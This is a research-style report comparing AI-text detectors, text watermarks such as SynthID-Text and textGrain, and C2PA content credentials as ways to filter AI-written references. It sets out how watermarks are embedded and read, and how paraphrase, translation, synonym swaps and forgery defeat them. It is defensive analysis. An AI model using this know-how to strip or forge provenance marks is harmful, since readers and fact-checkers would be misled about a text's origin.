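| Judge | Human ideas, human prose (11,689 texts) | AI ideas, human prose (50) | AI ideas, AI prose (16,149) | Human ideas, AI prose (8,539) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who had the ideas?** | | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 72% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.8% | 64% | 93.2% | 97.7% |
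| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.9% | 62% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| IdeaLens | 99.7% | 68% | 85.0% | 95.5% |
| **Who wrote the prose?** | | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 96% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96% | 96.7% | not scored |

On ideas, GPT-6.1 Sol averages 90% across the four cases and IdeaLens averages 87%. These averages give the 50 texts with AI ideas in human prose as much weight as the 16,149 fully AI texts. On those 50, GPT-6.1 Sol beats IdeaLens by only two texts.

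Rajendhran and colleagues tested IdeaLens on the same 50 stories, and seven of the eight people who wrote *IdeaLens* worked on the November study. That study therefore adds new judges but no evidence from other texts of this kind.

Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy on a smaller sample of 860 documents, did much better on these stories, correctly identifying the ideas as AI's in 49 of the 50. In the same sample, it recognised human ideas in all of the fully human texts and in 99.3% of the texts with human ideas and AI prose. Its training data ends in June 2026, before the stories came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. This is good evidence that a judge can recognise a person's retelling of AI ideas, at least in short fiction. The model costs about $195 per 1,000 documents, and the researchers did not run it on the full collection.

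False positives on prose were very rare. Among 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, an FPR of about 0.01%, and Pangram 4.1 flagged none. With one error in a sample this size, a true rate of up to about 0.05% is plausible. The researchers had removed non-English texts and pages they suspected of containing AI text or machine translation, but a filter in real use would have to classify these too.

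Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram 4.1 labelled human. Some of the flagged articles may be AI-written and missed by Pangram.

The reasons that models give for their verdicts can also mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models were widespread as proof that a text was human. When it did this with human texts that AI had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose changed, so the model may have reached its verdicts in some other way.

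One of the study's 12 authors works for Pangram, which also donated credits for using its detector. The main finding, that general-purpose models match Pangram's product, does not favour the company. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1.

However, leaving out texts that express human ideas in AI prose improves Pangram's results. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged an average of 56% of such texts across 12 datasets. If Pangram 4.1 flagged the same share here, its average accuracy on prose would fall from 98% to about 87%. The researchers left these texts out of Pangram's score because Pangram and the datasets define AI prose differently.

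### How much AI makes a text AI-written

The November study counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, however little the model changed. In one of its datasets, OpAI-Bench, the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words, or about 10 words in a 500-word article. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a threshold.

A detector's error rate on mixed text depends on how AI text is defined. OpAI-Bench takes 4,145 human drafts through eight rounds of AI editing. Pangram 4 flagged none of the texts after the first round and 48.5% after the eighth. Its false negative rate after the first round was 100% by the benchmark's definition, but it may have made no mistakes by Pangram's own. IdeaLens flagged at most 0.6% of the texts after any round, which is correct if the ideas remained human.

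Someone using a detector also has to combine its labels for parts of a text into one verdict. Rajendhran and colleagues added the share of a text that Pangram labelled AI to half the share it labelled AI-assisted, and counted the text as AI if the total reached 50%. Suppose a chatbot wrote 400 words of a 1,000-word article and a person wrote the rest. The total is 40%, so the article counts as human. If the chatbot also edited the other 600 words enough for Pangram to label them AI-assisted, the total rises to 70%, and the article counts as AI.

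*ARB* describes work by Dycke and colleagues, who define an explicit threshold, τ, as the smallest share of AI tokens at which a whole document counts as AI-written. An article with 30% AI tokens counts as AI-written if τ is 20% and human-written if τ is 50%. Two detectors that use different values of τ can therefore disagree about the article even if both measure its AI share correctly.

Detectors can also be tested on locating the AI passages in a text, either by finding the point where it switches between human and machine writing or by labelling every sentence. This would suit a reference filter, because a checker often needs only one passage. In the November study, someone had added an AI-written summary to some old web pages. A detector might label such a page "human" as a whole, but a checker who relied on the summary would be using AI text.

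Good results on artificial test sets may not carry over to real documents. Dycke and colleagues recorded people as they wrote with a language model and compared the resulting texts with artificial ones. The artificial texts differed from the real ones in how much was AI-written, how often the writing switched between person and machine, and how different the two styles were.

### AI rewrites of human and AI drafts

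*ARB* tests whether rewriting has the same effect on human and AI drafts. It starts with 1,800 human texts, split equally among news, stories and general web writing. For each human text, each of four small open language models rewrote it, wrote a new text on the same topic and then rewrote that new text.

The next table shows the share of texts that each detector flagged. The first two columns come from *ARB*, with thresholds that gave an FPR of 1%. Rajendhran and colleagues ran the other two detectors on the same collection.

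| Text | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Pangram 4 | IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 93.5% | 91.2% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| AI text, rewritten by the same AI | 83.0% | 78.3% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Human text, rewritten by AI | 15.1% | 30.8% | 53.3% | 1.9% |

Rewriting by itself did little to hide AI text, so the low rates in the bottom row must depend partly on the human originals. The models had instructions to keep the original facts and names, which may have left the rewritten human texts too unpredictable for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT to flag. The models may also have changed one kind of draft more than the other, so *ARB* does not attribute the whole gap to who wrote the draft.

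Binoculars is cheaper than IdeaLens but may be a poor substitute for it. It passes most human texts that AI has rewritten and catches most AI texts, but it flagged none of the 50 stories that people wrote from AI plans, and it caught only about 40% of fully AI texts on average across the larger set of tests by Rajendhran and colleagues. The models in *ARB* have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and their writing may be easier to detect than that of the best chatbots.

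### Which mixed texts a filter should keep

A filter for independence should keep texts whose content comes from evidence that the AI system under test did not supply, even if AI worked on the wording. The four cases help with three common kinds of reference.

If a scientist writes a paper in Portuguese and a language model translates it into English, the English prose is AI-generated but the ideas are still the scientist's. A filter should keep the paper if the translation is accurate. Current detectors rarely flag such texts. Pangram 4 and IdeaLens each flagged about 0.1% of 1,493 human-written peer reviews that a model had translated. In another test, Pangram 4 flagged 2.2% of human-written web pages that a model had translated into English.

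Translation could also help a filter find AI text in other languages. Pangram 4 caught 78.5% of AI texts in 24 languages, but none of those in Amharic. After a model translated the texts into English, Pangram 4 caught all of them. The drawback is that it also flagged 97.0% of AI texts based on complete human outlines, up from 51.3% before translation.

A filter should also keep a copy-edited article, as long as the editing added no new claims. Detectors differ widely on such text. After a language model made minor corrections to students' essays, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of them and IdeaLens flagged 0.5%. After a fuller rewrite that kept the content, Pangram 4 flagged 94.3% and IdeaLens 2.6%. Rajendhran and colleagues also ran both detectors on abstracts that a model had generated from human-written ones, using the collection by Karr and colleagues. Pangram 4 flagged 96.4% of the generated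 abstracts and IdeaLens 8.2%. But if an AI editor adds an example or a statistic, that addition is an AI idea, and a checker should not treat it as independent evidence.

A filter should reject **a person's retelling of a chatbot's answer** unless the writer checked the claims against other sources. Pangram will usually let it through because a person wrote it. IdeaLens and the general-purpose models might catch it, though the only evidence for this comes from the 50 stories.

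A hypothetical collection of 1,000 pages shows the difference between filtering by prose and filtering by ideas. The calculation uses the average flag rates that Rajendhran and colleagues report for each case.

| Type of page | In the collection | Admitted by Pangram 4 | Admitted by IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human prose | 600 | 598 | 596 |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 200 | 88 | 189 |
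| AI ideas, AI prose | 150 | 4 | 13 |
| AI ideas, human prose | 50 | 46 | 16 |
| **Share with AI ideas** | **20%** | **6.8%** | **3.6%** |

IdeaLens admits more good pages and fewer bad ones, but its lower share of AI ideas depends on the 68% detection rate measured on the 50 stories. If it caught only 8% of factual retellings, as Pangram 4 did with the stories, the share would be 7.0%, slightly higher than Pangram's. It would still keep about 100 more pages with human ideas.

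Idea provenance is also not quite the same as independence. IdeaLens classifies each document as a whole, so a single figure that a reporter took from a chatbot would probably not change the result. A filter based on IdeaLens might also reject a report that a chatbot wrote from a scientist's field notes, even though the notes contain the kind of separate evidence that a checker needs. When a language model wrote peer reviews from a human reviewer's notes, IdeaLens gave an average probability of 68.5% that the ideas came from AI, close to the 77.1% it gave to reviews that a model wrote from the paper alone.

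## Watermark tests and the use of watermarks in practice

An AI-text detector estimates from a text's style whether a person or a model wrote it. A watermark gives more direct evidence, but only if the model's operator added one, enough of it survives later changes, and the person checking the text can use the program that reads it.

### How a green-list watermark works

In the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, software takes three steps before the model writes each token:

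1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to seed a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token. The model then draws the next token as usual.

The bonus multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ. With δ = 2, that factor is about 7.4, so if a green token and a red token would otherwise be equally likely, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. The lists change with every token, so no word is favoured throughout the text.

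The reader program needs the text and the key but not the model. It reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The program calculates how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose that 130 of 200 words are green, that γ = 0.5 and that each word is one token. Chance alone would give about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. An operator who can accept a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% could set the threshold as low as z = 2.33.

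The formula assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others. This assumption fails on repetitive text, such as a list of similar entries, because a repeated pair of tokens has the same colour each time. A reader program can avoid the problem by counting each pair only once.

If 65% of the words are green, z rises with the length of the text, from 2.1 for 50 words to 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. Human writing around a marked passage lowers z. If the 200 marked words are part of a 2,000-word page, about 1,030 words on the page will be green, and z for the whole page is 1.3.

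*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta whose detection program searches a document for the passages with the strongest signal. The program could still find marked text when the document was ten times as long as the marked part, while tests of the whole document failed. But testing many passages raises the chance of a false flag, just as testing many pages of a website does, so the program needs a stricter threshold for each passage.

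### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both use versions of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain how it chooses each token:

1. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities. A likely word may come up more than once.
2. The secret key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a pseudorandom number, called its g-value (unrelated to the count g above).
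3. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher g-value goes through to the next round. The model writes the overall winner.

More rounds make the mark stronger. To check a text, the reader program recalculates the g-values of its tokens and averages them. If g-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unmarked text averages about 0.5. The higher of two such values averages 0.67, so marked text tends to score above 0.5.

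A green-list watermark makes some words more likely. SynthID-Text has a setting that avoids this by drawing candidate words from the model's usual probabilities and using the key, instead of a random draw, to choose between them. Another setting gives a stronger watermark but shifts the wording.

Both methods leave little signal in factual prose, where the model often has only one suitable word. Suppose a tournament has eight candidates. If one word has a probability of 99%, it fills all eight places 92% of the time, and the g-values then can't affect the choice. If two words each have a probability of 50%, one of them fills all eight places less than 1% of the time.

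Sander and colleagues calculate how the amount of choice affects Gumbel-max, the method on which TextSeal builds. It gives every possible token a pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. The reader program adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text. For T tokens of unmarked text, the sum averages T, with a standard deviation of √T. For marked text, it averages at least

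T + (π²/6 − 1) × H

where H is the entropy of the text in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Each bit of entropy therefore adds at least 0.45 to the average score. A 200-token text with 1 bit per token should score about 89 points above unmarked text, which is more than six standard deviations. With 0.1 bits per token, the guaranteed lead is only 9 points, well within the normal variation of unmarked text. The text would have to be 100 times as long to restore the lead of six standard deviations.

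### What the Gemini trial measured

Google's largest published trial of SynthID-Text, from 2024, covered nearly 20 million Gemini responses. The company served a watermarked model to some of its users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users. It found no statistically significant difference.

Nemecek and colleagues note that Google used the setting that leaves each response's probabilities unchanged, so equal ratings were to be expected. They add that Google ran the trial itself and published only overall results. The trial is good evidence that users did not notice a drop in quality. But it did not measure how often the reader program recognises Gemini's text after someone has edited it and put it on a website, and a reference filter depends on that figure.

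### Detection by length and subject

Nemecek and colleagues used public code for SynthID-Text to test how well its watermark can be detected. Two open-weight chatbots, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered about 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark. The chatbots also wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems. For each text length, the researchers set the detection threshold so that 1% of the unmarked texts were wrongly flagged as watermarked.

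The reader program recognised 39% of the marked prose at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. On code, it did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 on prose. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most of the rest were too short to contain much of the watermark signal.

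Two other tests with a nominal FPR of 1% had much better results. *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* (Desmarais) reports OpenAI's figures for textGrain, a watermark the company introduced in October 2026. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) compares 11 schemes, including SynthID-Text.

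| Test | Watermark | Marked text | Recognised at 200 tokens | Recognised at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues | SynthID-Text | Answers to open-ended questions | 39% | 56–59% |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Answers to psychology questions | about 80% | about 95% |
| Schäfer and colleagues | SynthID-Text | Continuations of web pages | 99.9% | not tested |

The gap between 39% and 99.9% for the same method probably comes largely from how freely the models could choose their words. Schäfer and colleagues gave a small model the first 30 tokens of a web page and let it continue freely. They also stopped it from repeating any run of four tokens, which adds variety. A chatbot answering a question has less freedom. The two teams may also have used different watermark strengths, and Nemecek and colleagues used a watermark detector that takes a plain average, though Google also provides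 a trained one.

The tests on answers to questions are more relevant to a reference filter, since most AI-written pages presumably begin as a chatbot's response to a request. Even OpenAI's 80% may overestimate detection for many references. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports much lower detection rates for mathematics and recipes, which leave less choice of words.

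An operator may also switch its watermark off where the next word is highly predictable. Nemecek and colleagues say that no company has disclosed whether it does this, at what level of predictability, or for how much of its output. A checker therefore cannot know how much of the factual text from a watermarked model has no watermark.

### Losses after editing, paraphrase and translation

Schäfer and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the watermarked texts or translate them into German and French. The table shows the share of these texts that the reader programs still recognised for four of the 11 schemes. DEW is the researchers' own scheme, shown in the stronger of its two versions. ATW survived paraphrasing best.

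| Watermark | Unchanged | Paraphrased | In German | In French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| DEW | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

Translation replaces almost every token, so it reduced detection of the first three watermarks to about the level of false positives. DEW does better because it gives similar bonuses to words with similar meanings, even in different languages, but it lowers the quality of the text somewhat. When a language model compared marked and unmarked texts, it chose the unmarked ones more often with DEW, but chose both about equally often with SynthID-Text.

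The researchers set the thresholds using unmarked English text from the same model. They do not know the false positive rate on paraphrased or translated text, so it may be higher or lower than 1% for the detection rates in the last three columns.

Much smaller changes can also hide a watermark. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced textGrain's detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% reduced it to 17%. As in the simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, each new word can disrupt the signal at several positions.

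All these tests assume that the rewriting adds no mark of its own, but in practice it might. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, since Claude chooses every word. If Claude paraphrases an article written with ChatGPT, OpenAI's mark may disappear, but the new version should carry Anthropic's. A filter would need reader programs from both companies to benefit from this.

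### A forensic audit and the deployed systems

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested whether watermarks are reliable enough to serve as evidence in court. Their results for SynthID-Text were poor:

- The reader program failed to recognise 24 of 30 unaltered marked texts (80%).
- It wrongly flagged 10 of 184 unmarked control texts (5.4%).
- After paraphrasing, it lost the mark in 58 of 59 cases where it had recognised the original.

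The texts were only 50 tokens long, or fewer than 40 words, which makes detection very difficult. Tamim and Khan also tested a green-list watermark with a threshold of z = 4. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs at least 40 green tokens to reach that threshold, so it is unsurprising that the program missed 70% of the green-list texts.

For SynthID-Text, the program flagged a text if its score was above 0.53 and labelled it "uncertain" if the score was between 0.47 and 0.53. All 24 missed texts were in the uncertain range. Nemecek and colleagues adjusted their threshold for each text length to get a false positive rate of 1%, but Tamim and Khan used the same cut-offs throughout. The 5.4% therefore applies only to one setting on very short texts. A stricter threshold would reduce false positives but miss more watermarked text.

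The figure of 58 out of 59 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The program had recognised only six of the 30 original texts, so all 59 paraphrases must come from those six. The 184 controls were a language model's paraphrases of human writing, and some may come from the same original.

Tamim and Khan acknowledge that they tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text, not the system Google uses. Their error rates should not be taken as estimates for Gemini or Claude. But other research supports the finding that paraphrasing removes many watermarks. *WaterPark*, a larger test from 2025 that they cite, found that moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%. One rewrite by ChatGPT brought the detection rates of all ten watermarks in that test below 30%.

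Nobody outside the companies can currently tell whether the deployed systems do better. Nemecek and colleagues explain that finding out would require marked and unmarked text from the same model, a reader program that gives a score instead of a verdict, and details of the settings. An organisation with access to a company's reader program could at least test it on texts like its own references, using the kind of calibrated error limits that Delbianco and colleagues propose.

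### When human writing reads as marked

Some false attributions happen by chance. In the earlier example of 10,000 web pages, a reader program with an FPR of 1% would flag about 76 of the 7,600 pages without AI text. The problem grows as more companies add watermarks. If a checker runs five reader programs on every page, each with an FPR of 1% and independent errors, about 5% of human-written pages will get at least one false flag.

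Human writing can also carry a real watermark after Claude has translated or edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who tidy up their own press releases with Claude. But Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, its few changes may not contain enough of the watermark to be detected.

Sander and colleagues showed that a model trained on watermarked text can inherit a detectable trace of the watermark. A company can use this trace to check whether a competitor has copied its model, but it also means that a watermark may identify the wrong source. Tamim and Khan cite research in which people forged watermarks. Someone could forge a watermark to make a filter reject a reliable page, so a checker should examine a watermarked page more closely if it is the only source on a question.

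### Article 50 and the code of practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the rules on making watermark detection work across systems do not apply until February 2, 2027. According to Cybernews, companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

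Organisations that use AI systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The law exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains that news organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify. A newspaper could therefore publish an AI-written article without a visible label if an editor had checked it. The AI company would still have to mark the text, but a filter could not rely on the newspaper's labels to identify it.

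The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, 2026, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the law. It states that signing is voluntary and that the code adds no obligations to those in the law. Providers who sign agree to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, to offer a way of detecting them, and to test both the marks and the detection method before they release a system. The code combines several kinds of marking, including digitally signed metadata.

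About 190 organisations had signed the EU code by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The code has one section for companies that provide AI systems and another for organisations that use them, and signatories choose the sections that apply to them. A checker therefore cannot tell from the total how many companies watermark their text.

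The code requires marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. Desmarais reports that the law sets no clear benchmark for how well a watermark has to work, so it is uncertain whether textGrain complies. Nemecek and colleagues say that Article 50 does not require companies to use a common test or to let outsiders audit their systems.

### Who marks text and who can read the marks

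Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all announced watermarks for text, but their coverage differs widely.

| Company | Text that carries its watermark | Who can read the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Text from Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | Google has released the code, but reading Gemini's mark also requires its secret key |
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, plus some business customers |
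| OpenAI | Text from ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU, plus some text from developers who opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic first applied its watermark to new models and has since extended it to older ones. It now lists 19 watermarked models, going back to Claude Opus 3. In six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

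OpenAI began more cautiously. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that developers anywhere can turn on the watermark for selected models, but it is off by default. Text that an American user generates with ChatGPT will therefore normally have no watermark, even if people in Europe later read it on a website.

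Meta has published TextSeal and Microsoft has signed the code, but neither fact shows that their chatbots' text carries a watermark that a checker could read. Each company that adds watermarks uses its own method and keys, and no shared service checks a page against all of them.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its reader program to the general public. A fact-checking organisation may qualify for access to Anthropic's program, but a company that sells an automated fact-checker may not. According to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*, OpenAI says it restricted access partly because of the watermark's limitations.

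Watermarking a model also leaves a gap for older text, because it does not change what the model has already generated. Most pages that people produced with Claude or ChatGPT before August 2026 therefore have no watermark, and a filter will keep encountering them for years.

Some users are also trying to avoid the marks. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than 10,000 users of the software site GitHub had starred, or bookmarked, a tool that supposedly removes Claude's watermark. Nobody had published evidence that the tool worked.

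### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The usual watermarks are part of the software that picks each token, not the model itself. Schäfer and colleagues note that someone running the model locally can therefore typically switch them off.

Paul, Weiss explains that Article 50's obligations apply to AI systems rather than to the underlying models, so they extend to companies that build products on someone else's model. A company that sells a writing tool in the EU has to mark the tool's output even if the tool uses an open-weight model. But someone who wants to fill a website with unmarked articles can run the same model without the tool.

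### What a filter can do with a mark

A checker who finds a watermark can exclude the page, or look for the human original if the page seems to be a translation. A page without a watermark may still be AI-written.

In the earlier example, 24% of a collection was AI text and half of that text came from models that add a readable mark. The following table adds OpenAI's detection rates for 400-token passages and an FPR of 1%.

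| Changes to the marked text | Marked pages recognised | All AI pages caught | Residual contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 46% | 15% |
| 10% of words replaced | 66% | 33% | 18% |
| Up to 25% of words replaced | 17% | 8.5% | 23% |

More than half of the AI pages get through even when they are unedited. A filter that treated every unmarked page as human-written would misclassify roughly one page in seven at best and nearly one in four at worst.

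Watermarks may be more useful alongside a detector, because the two can fail on different texts. Asking a chatbot to imitate an author makes its style harder to recognise but does not remove its watermark. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 25% of scientific passages that imitated a particular author. If half of those passages had carried a readable watermark and a program had recognised 80% of those watermarks, the two filters together would have missed 15%. Scientific prose may offer too few word choices for a detection rate of 80%, so the real benefit could be smaller. Adding a watermark check would help even less with humanized text, because the rewording that hides it from a detector also destroys much of the watermark.

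## What signed credentials and dated copies can prove

Any publisher can attach a content credential to an article, even one written without AI, whereas only the company that runs a language model can watermark the model's output. But anyone checking the credential still has to trust the publisher's account of how the reporter wrote the article.

### How a credential works

Suppose a newspaper reports that a new bridge cost €40 million. To create a C2PA credential for the article, its software takes five steps:

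1. **Assertions.** It lists statements about the article, which C2PA calls assertions. C2PA (2025) defines 20 standard kinds and lets publishers add their own. Every credential must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash.
2. **Hash.** It computes the hash, which would change if anyone altered the €40 million figure. The hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the credential, because a credential can't contain a hash of itself.
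3. **Claim.** It combines the assertions into a single record, the claim, which also contains a hash of each assertion so that nobody can swap one for another.
4. **Signature.** It signs the claim with a private key and adds a certificate, which identifies the key's owner and lets anyone check the signature.
5. **Time-stamp.** It sends a code derived from the signature to an outside time-stamping service, which returns a signed record of the date and time.

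The time-stamp is optional, but according to C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), a credential without one stops being valid when the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. With a time-stamp, a reader's software can confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the newspaper used it. The newspaper can also state its own time of signing, but no outside party vouches for that.

Anyone can create a key and sign an article, so the reader's software also checks who issued the certificate. C2PA maintains one list of trusted issuers for signing certificates and another for time-stamping services. The standard distinguishes three results for a credential:

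| Result | What the software has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The credential follows the standard's format |
| Valid | Nobody has changed the credential since the signing, and the certificate was in date and not revoked |
| Trusted | The certificate also comes from a trusted issuer |

A spammer with a home-made certificate could produce a valid credential, but not a trusted one. The software separately checks whether the article still matches its hash.

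None of these checks tests whether the assertions are true. C2PA states that credentials do not make "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". It adds that accurate information about an article's origin cannot show that the article is correct. If the newspaper got the cost of the bridge wrong, its article would still pass every check.

### Whose signature it is

The trusted signer is usually a product, not a publisher. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that C2PA now lets only approved hardware and software sign the main record. A "trusted" result therefore shows that an approved tool signed the article, but anyone could have used it.

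A credential shows that a particular newspaper vouches for an article only if it includes a separate identity statement signed with the newspaper's own certificate. The certificate costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year. Software can check it against IPTC's list of verified news publishers. IPTC verifies that the publishers on the list publish journalism, but does not judge its quality or truth.

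A filter that accepts content signed with any trusted tool would admit a content farm that pays for approved signing software. Accepting only listed publishers would keep the farm out but also exclude most scientists, government agencies and small websites.

### Three ways to attach a credential to text

An image file has a place for extra data, but plain text contains only characters. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard therefore provides three methods for text. Encypher, a company that sells signing services, describes them in the documentation for its free software library.

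| Method | Where the credential goes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | At the end of the text | Plain text that people copy and paste |
| Comment block | In a comment or header that readers normally don't see, as a link or as encoded data | Source code, settings files, Markdown |
| HTML | In the head of a web page, as a link or as encoded data | Web pages |

The first method uses variation selectors, which are invisible characters that normally change the appearance of the character before them. Unicode, the international standard for text characters, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. A credential of 5,000 bytes would add about 5,000 of these characters, more than the visible text of many news stories.

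Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this use of variation selectors breaks Unicode's rules. They accept that the design is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text, since the characters come in a block. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, the C2PA standard recommends the method only where no other is feasible.

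### What happens when an article changes

Suppose the newspaper signs the web page of its bridge story with the HTML method and also sends out a plain-text version signed with invisible characters.

| What happens | Web page | Plain-text version |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper signs the article | All checks pass | All checks pass |
| An editor corrects the cost without signing again | The hash fails, the other checks pass | The hash fails, the other checks pass |
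| The editor corrects the cost and signs again | All checks pass | All checks pass |
| Someone copies a paragraph from the middle | No credential to check | No credential to check |
| Someone copies the last paragraph and everything after it | No credential to check | The hash fails, the other checks pass |
| Someone converts the whole article to ordinary plain text | No credential to check | All checks pass if every character survives |

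If a publisher corrects a signed article without signing it again, the signature, certificate and time-stamp still pass their checks because they protect the credential, which hasn't changed. Only the hash check fails, because the article no longer matches the hash in the credential. Either an honest correction or tampering can cause this mismatch, so a filter that requires a matching hash would reject both.

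If the editor signs the revised article, the new credential can include the old one as part of the article's history. But the old text has been replaced, so a reader can't check it against the old hash. C2PA therefore has the signing software check the old version and record the result. A checker still needs an archived copy to see what the newspaper first reported.

Text copied from the web page doesn't include the credential, which is in a part of the page that readers don't see. Text copied from the end of the plain-text version can include the whole credential, but the hash covers the full article and won't match one paragraph. The newspaper also can't embed a separate credential after every paragraph, because Encypher's library reports an error if a text contains more than one.

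Converting a page to plain text removes HTML credentials too, and automated filters often work from extracted text. For example, Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, offers files containing only the words of each page. A filter that reads those files would find no HTML credentials, even if every publisher used them.

The invisible characters can survive conversion, but some software removes them. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the hash ignores differences in how computers store accented letters. It would still fail to match if a program replaced curly quotation marks with straight ones or changed the line breaks.

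C2PA also allows publishers to keep credentials in an online database and look them up by a fingerprint of the content. WritersLogic's *c2pa_text_binding* (2026) provides an interface for text fingerprints that are meant to survive reformatting and partial changes. A match could lead a checker from a copied paragraph to the original article, though the hash still wouldn't be valid for the copy. If five pages led to the same bridge story, the checker would know to count them as one source. IPTC warns that fingerprints can produce false matches and misses.

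### What an honest publisher can get wrong

A publisher can unknowingly sign a false statement about AI use. Suppose the bridge reporter asked a chatbot to write the story, pasted it into the newspaper's publishing system and told nobody. The system would record that a person created the article, the editor would have no reason to object, and all the checks would pass. IPTC confirms that credential-reading software does not test the content for AI.

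The standard describes how content came about with a set of source types, most of which IPTC maintains. Three of them are particularly relevant to text:

| Source type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Generative AI made the content | A chatbot writes an article from a short request |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Generative AI made or edited part of the content | An editor adds a chatbot's summary to a reporter's article |
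| `digitalCreation` | A person made the content with tools other than generative AI | A reporter types an article |

Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* added a similar type for AI-generated data, such as a table of figures.

The category for partly AI-made content does not specify how much the AI contributed, so an article with a one-sentence AI summary could get the same label as an article that is nine-tenths AI-written. The source types also describe how the wording was produced, not where the ideas came from. `digitalCreation` would be a truthful label for a blogger's retelling of a chatbot's answer, while a chatbot's translation of a scientist's paper would get an AI label.

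A declaration of AI use is more reliable than a declaration of human authorship, because few publishers have a reason to claim falsely that AI wrote their work. A filter could therefore use credentials to find AI text, but should not treat the remaining signed pages as human-written.

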